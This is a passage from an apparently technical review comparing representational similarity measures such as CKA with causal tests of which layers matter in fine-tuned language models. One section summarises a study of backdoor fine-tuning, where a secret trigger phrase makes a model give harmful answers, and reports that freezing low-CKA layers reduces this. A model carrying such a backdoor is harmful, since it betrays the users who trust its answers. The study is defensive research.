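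To find the parts of each fine-tuned model that matter for its task, Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another component. For each edge, the method compares the normal input with one in which a mask replaces the key words, and calculates

score = |average of ∇L · Δa|

Here Δa is the difference that the edge makes to the receiving component's activations, L measures the model's preference for the right answer, and ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to those activations. The score estimates how much L would change if the edge carried the corrupted signal.

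The 400 highest-scoring edges were concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. Li and colleagues call the relation between the amount of change and causal importance weak, but they give no correlation coefficient. They compare importance with attention patterns layer by layer but not with CKA, so the evidence that a CKA profile would miss the important layers is indirect.

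Because the attribution scores are estimates based on gradients, the researchers also replaced the signals on the selected edges with corrupted ones and measured the result. This lowered task performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for the same number of random edges. High-scoring edges therefore matter more than most, although corrupting random edges also does severe damage. The scores are also somewhat unstable. In GPT-2, replacing the key words with an ordinary word instead of a mask produced edge rankings that correlated at only 0.71 to 0.72 with the original ones. This instability would weaken any measured relation between importance and change.

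A larger issue is that the two quantities measure different things. Attribution patching shows which parts the fine-tuned model uses now. A layer that was essential before fine-tuning and still works the same way would have high importance but no change. An experimenter has to undo the changes to find out whether they matter.

### Undoing the change one group of layers at a time

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, used layer substitution to test which layers a fine-tuned model depends on. They fine-tuned a model, restored the original weights of one layer and a few neighbors on each side, and measured the loss on test data. If the loss rises sharply, the fine-tuned model depends on what those layers learned. They repeated this for every layer in five chat or instruction-tuned models, each fine-tuned on five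 data sets. The ranking of layers was fairly stable across data sets, with average rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87 depending on the model.

They then compared the ranking with a CKA profile computed before any fine-tuning. For each layer, this profile gives the average CKA between that layer and its neighbors in the same model. A low value means that the representation changes a lot in that part of the network. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the values were low between layers 8 and 14.

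The two profiles agreed closely. Across the 25 combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation between neighbor CKA and the loss after substitution ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. Fine-tuning mattered most in layers where the representation was already changing fast. The result did not hold for the LLaMA-2-7B base model, which has no chat training and whose correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15.

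Each point in both profiles covers a window of neighboring layers, so adjacent points share much of their data. A 32-layer model therefore provides far fewer than 32 independent comparisons, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance. The strong correlations are less likely to be due to chance because they appear in several models.

This is good evidence that CKA can carry information about function, but Liu and colleagues compare neighboring layers of one model, while Li and colleagues compare the same layer before and after training. Their results are compatible. If fine-tuning changed only the weights of layer 10, the largest drop in CKA could still occur at the end of the network, while substitution would correctly identify layer 10.

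The most direct test would be to correlate a before-and-after CKA profile with the effect of undoing the same changes, but neither study does this. The forgetting study by Ramasesh and colleagues comes closest, with CKA and weight restoration both pointing to the upper layers of image networks.

### When similarity guarantees the same function

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that similar representations do guarantee similar function if one defines both terms suitably. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations of an input X, and let Y be a task, such as naming the object in a picture. Write I(A; B | C) for the information that A provides about B when C is already known. The representations are functionally similar for the task if

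I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

so that neither adds anything about the answer once the other is known. They are representationally similar if the same holds with X in place of Y, meaning that both contain exactly the same information about the input.

If the input X fully determines the correct answer Y, then Z₂ can't add more information about Y than it adds about X. So if it adds nothing about X, it adds nothing about Y. Two representationally similar layers are therefore functionally similar for every task of this kind. But layers that are functionally similar on one task may still differ in their representations, because both can keep what the task needs while discarding different details of the input.

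This doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues, because the terms have different meanings. For Almudévar and Ortega, function is what the best possible readout could extract from a layer. If W₁ stays fixed and W₂ changes, the hidden layer still supports the same tasks, even though the network's outputs differ. Their definition of representational similarity also ignores geometry, so the two-unit layer with its second unit shrunk to a tenth is fully similar to the original, although the CKA between them is 0.71.

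The guarantee also requires the information to be exactly equal, which a high CKA score doesn't establish. In the network with an easy and a hard property, CKA was still 0.995 after the hard property had disappeared. Equality of information is hard to test in real networks and may be too easy to satisfy, since a layer that merely scrambles its input still contains all the information.

Almudévar and Ortega therefore also define similarity relative to a limited family of readouts, such as linear ones. An experimenter can test this similarity by stitching, which means training a small map that feeds one network's layer into the later layers of another. The score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the network that supplied the later layers. The experimenter has to stitch in both directions and keep the lower score, because success in one direction shows only that one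 layer contains the information the other network's later layers use. For example, a layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself is the required map, but recovering the input from the output may be impossible.

When the weights are fixed and no connection bypasses a layer, everything after that layer stays the same if every unit's activation in it stays the same. A direct distance of zero between activations therefore guarantees that the later layers compute the same thing. A CKA of 1 doesn't guarantee this, because CKA ignores rotations, shifts and rescaling of the activations, which can change what the next layer computes.

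### Patching activations

To learn whether a measured change affects behavior, the experimenter has to intervene on it. If only the input changed, the usual intervention is activation patching:

1. Run the reference input and record the activations.
2. Run the altered input and measure the output.
3. Run the altered input again, but replace the activations of one component with those from the reference run.
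4. Calculate the recovery: the difference between the patched and altered outputs, divided by the difference between the reference and altered outputs.

In the toy network, changing the input from (2, 1) to (1, 2) affects only unit 1 and lowers the output from 5 to 3. Restoring unit 1 brings the output back to 5, a recovery of 1. Restoring unit 2 leaves the output at 3. In the version with rescaled weights, unit 1 falls by 10 instead of 1, but restoring it still gives a recovery of 1, so the rescaling that changed CKA did not affect the patching result.

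If no connection bypasses a layer, restoring all its activations at every token position always gives a recovery of 1, whatever the layer's depth. This applies to the running activations of a Transformer, to which each layer adds its output. An experimenter can avoid this by restoring only what one layer adds, or only certain positions. Activations from a clean input also bring back information that noise or typing errors had destroyed, so a high recovery shows that the information passes through the patched component, but not that the component normally repairs the damage.

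Corrupting a component during a normal run, as Li and colleagues did with their edges, is the reverse of restoring one during a corrupted run. The two tests can give different results when two components carry the same signal. Corrupting one may then have no effect, while restoring one after both are corrupted may fully recover the network's behavior.

A patch also needs to be compared with others of equal size, because pushing activations far enough in any direction will disturb the output. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) shifted activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, and compared the effect with that of equally long shifts along ten random directions. He also cites his earlier work, in which a number-line geometry appeared at every layer of language models but had a causal role only at early layers.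 A similarity measure would have found that geometry at every layer, including those where it had no causal role.

### Swapping and freezing layers

When the changed factor is further training, the experimenter can swap layer weights between the old and new models. Putting the old layers back into the new model, as Liu and colleagues did, tests how much the new model depends on each change. Putting the new layers into the old model tests whether those changes are enough to produce the new behavior. Both swaps require the two models' units to correspond. They work best when training has changed the model only a little, because after larger changes a swapped layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. If the model was retrained from scratch, the experimenter needs a stitching map instead.

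Freezing a layer before training tests whether the model needs to change that layer to learn. Liu and colleagues applied this to backdoor attacks, in which an attacker fine-tunes a model to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appears. They froze either the five layers with the lowest neighbor CKA or the five with the highest. The table shows the share of test requests to which the fine-tuned model gave an answer GPT-4 rated maximally harmful.

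| Model | Nothing frozen | High-CKA layers frozen | Low-CKA layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Freezing any five layers helped considerably, so comparing only the first and last columns would exaggerate the importance of the chosen layers. The difference between the last two columns isolates the benefit of choosing the layers by CKA. When the researchers instead trained only five layers of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on harmless data, the loss also fell faster with the low-CKA layers than with the high-CKA ones.

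To study interference between tasks, Li and colleagues froze the components that were important for two tasks, fine-tuned the rest of the model on one task and tested it on the other. In all nine cases, the model did better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%. But the researchers did not report freezing an equal number of other components, so part of the benefit may come from changing less of the model.

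A layer that proves unnecessary when frozen may still have been important in the original training run, because other layers can learn the same thing when it is unavailable. Freezing and swapping can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same layer, much as retraining and deletion did in Tian's genome networks.

### Removing single directions

A layer can also contain changes that matter and others that don't, so experimenters may need to intervene on directions within it. Liu and colleagues removed the largest principal components of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's activations at layer 12 while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Without the largest component, 87% of the answers kept their meaning, and many lost only a stock opening phrase. In their published example, removing the top three made the model discuss each option in turn instead of stating a conclusion. Doing the same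 at layer 6 or 20 did not have this effect. The component with the most weight in CKA thus mainly affected the format of the answer.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that such tests usually examine directions that an analysis of variance or similarity has already found, so they miss any weakly represented property that the analysis missed. A strong intervention on one direction can also mask the contribution of others and make that direction look like the only cause. They recommend starting from a full description of the system's behavior. For a model compared with itself, this means testing every skill that the changed factor might affect, including those whose decline the similarity profile wouldn't predict. If a skill has declined and restoring the layers that changed most doesn't bring it back, the experimenter has to look for the cause in layers that barely changed.
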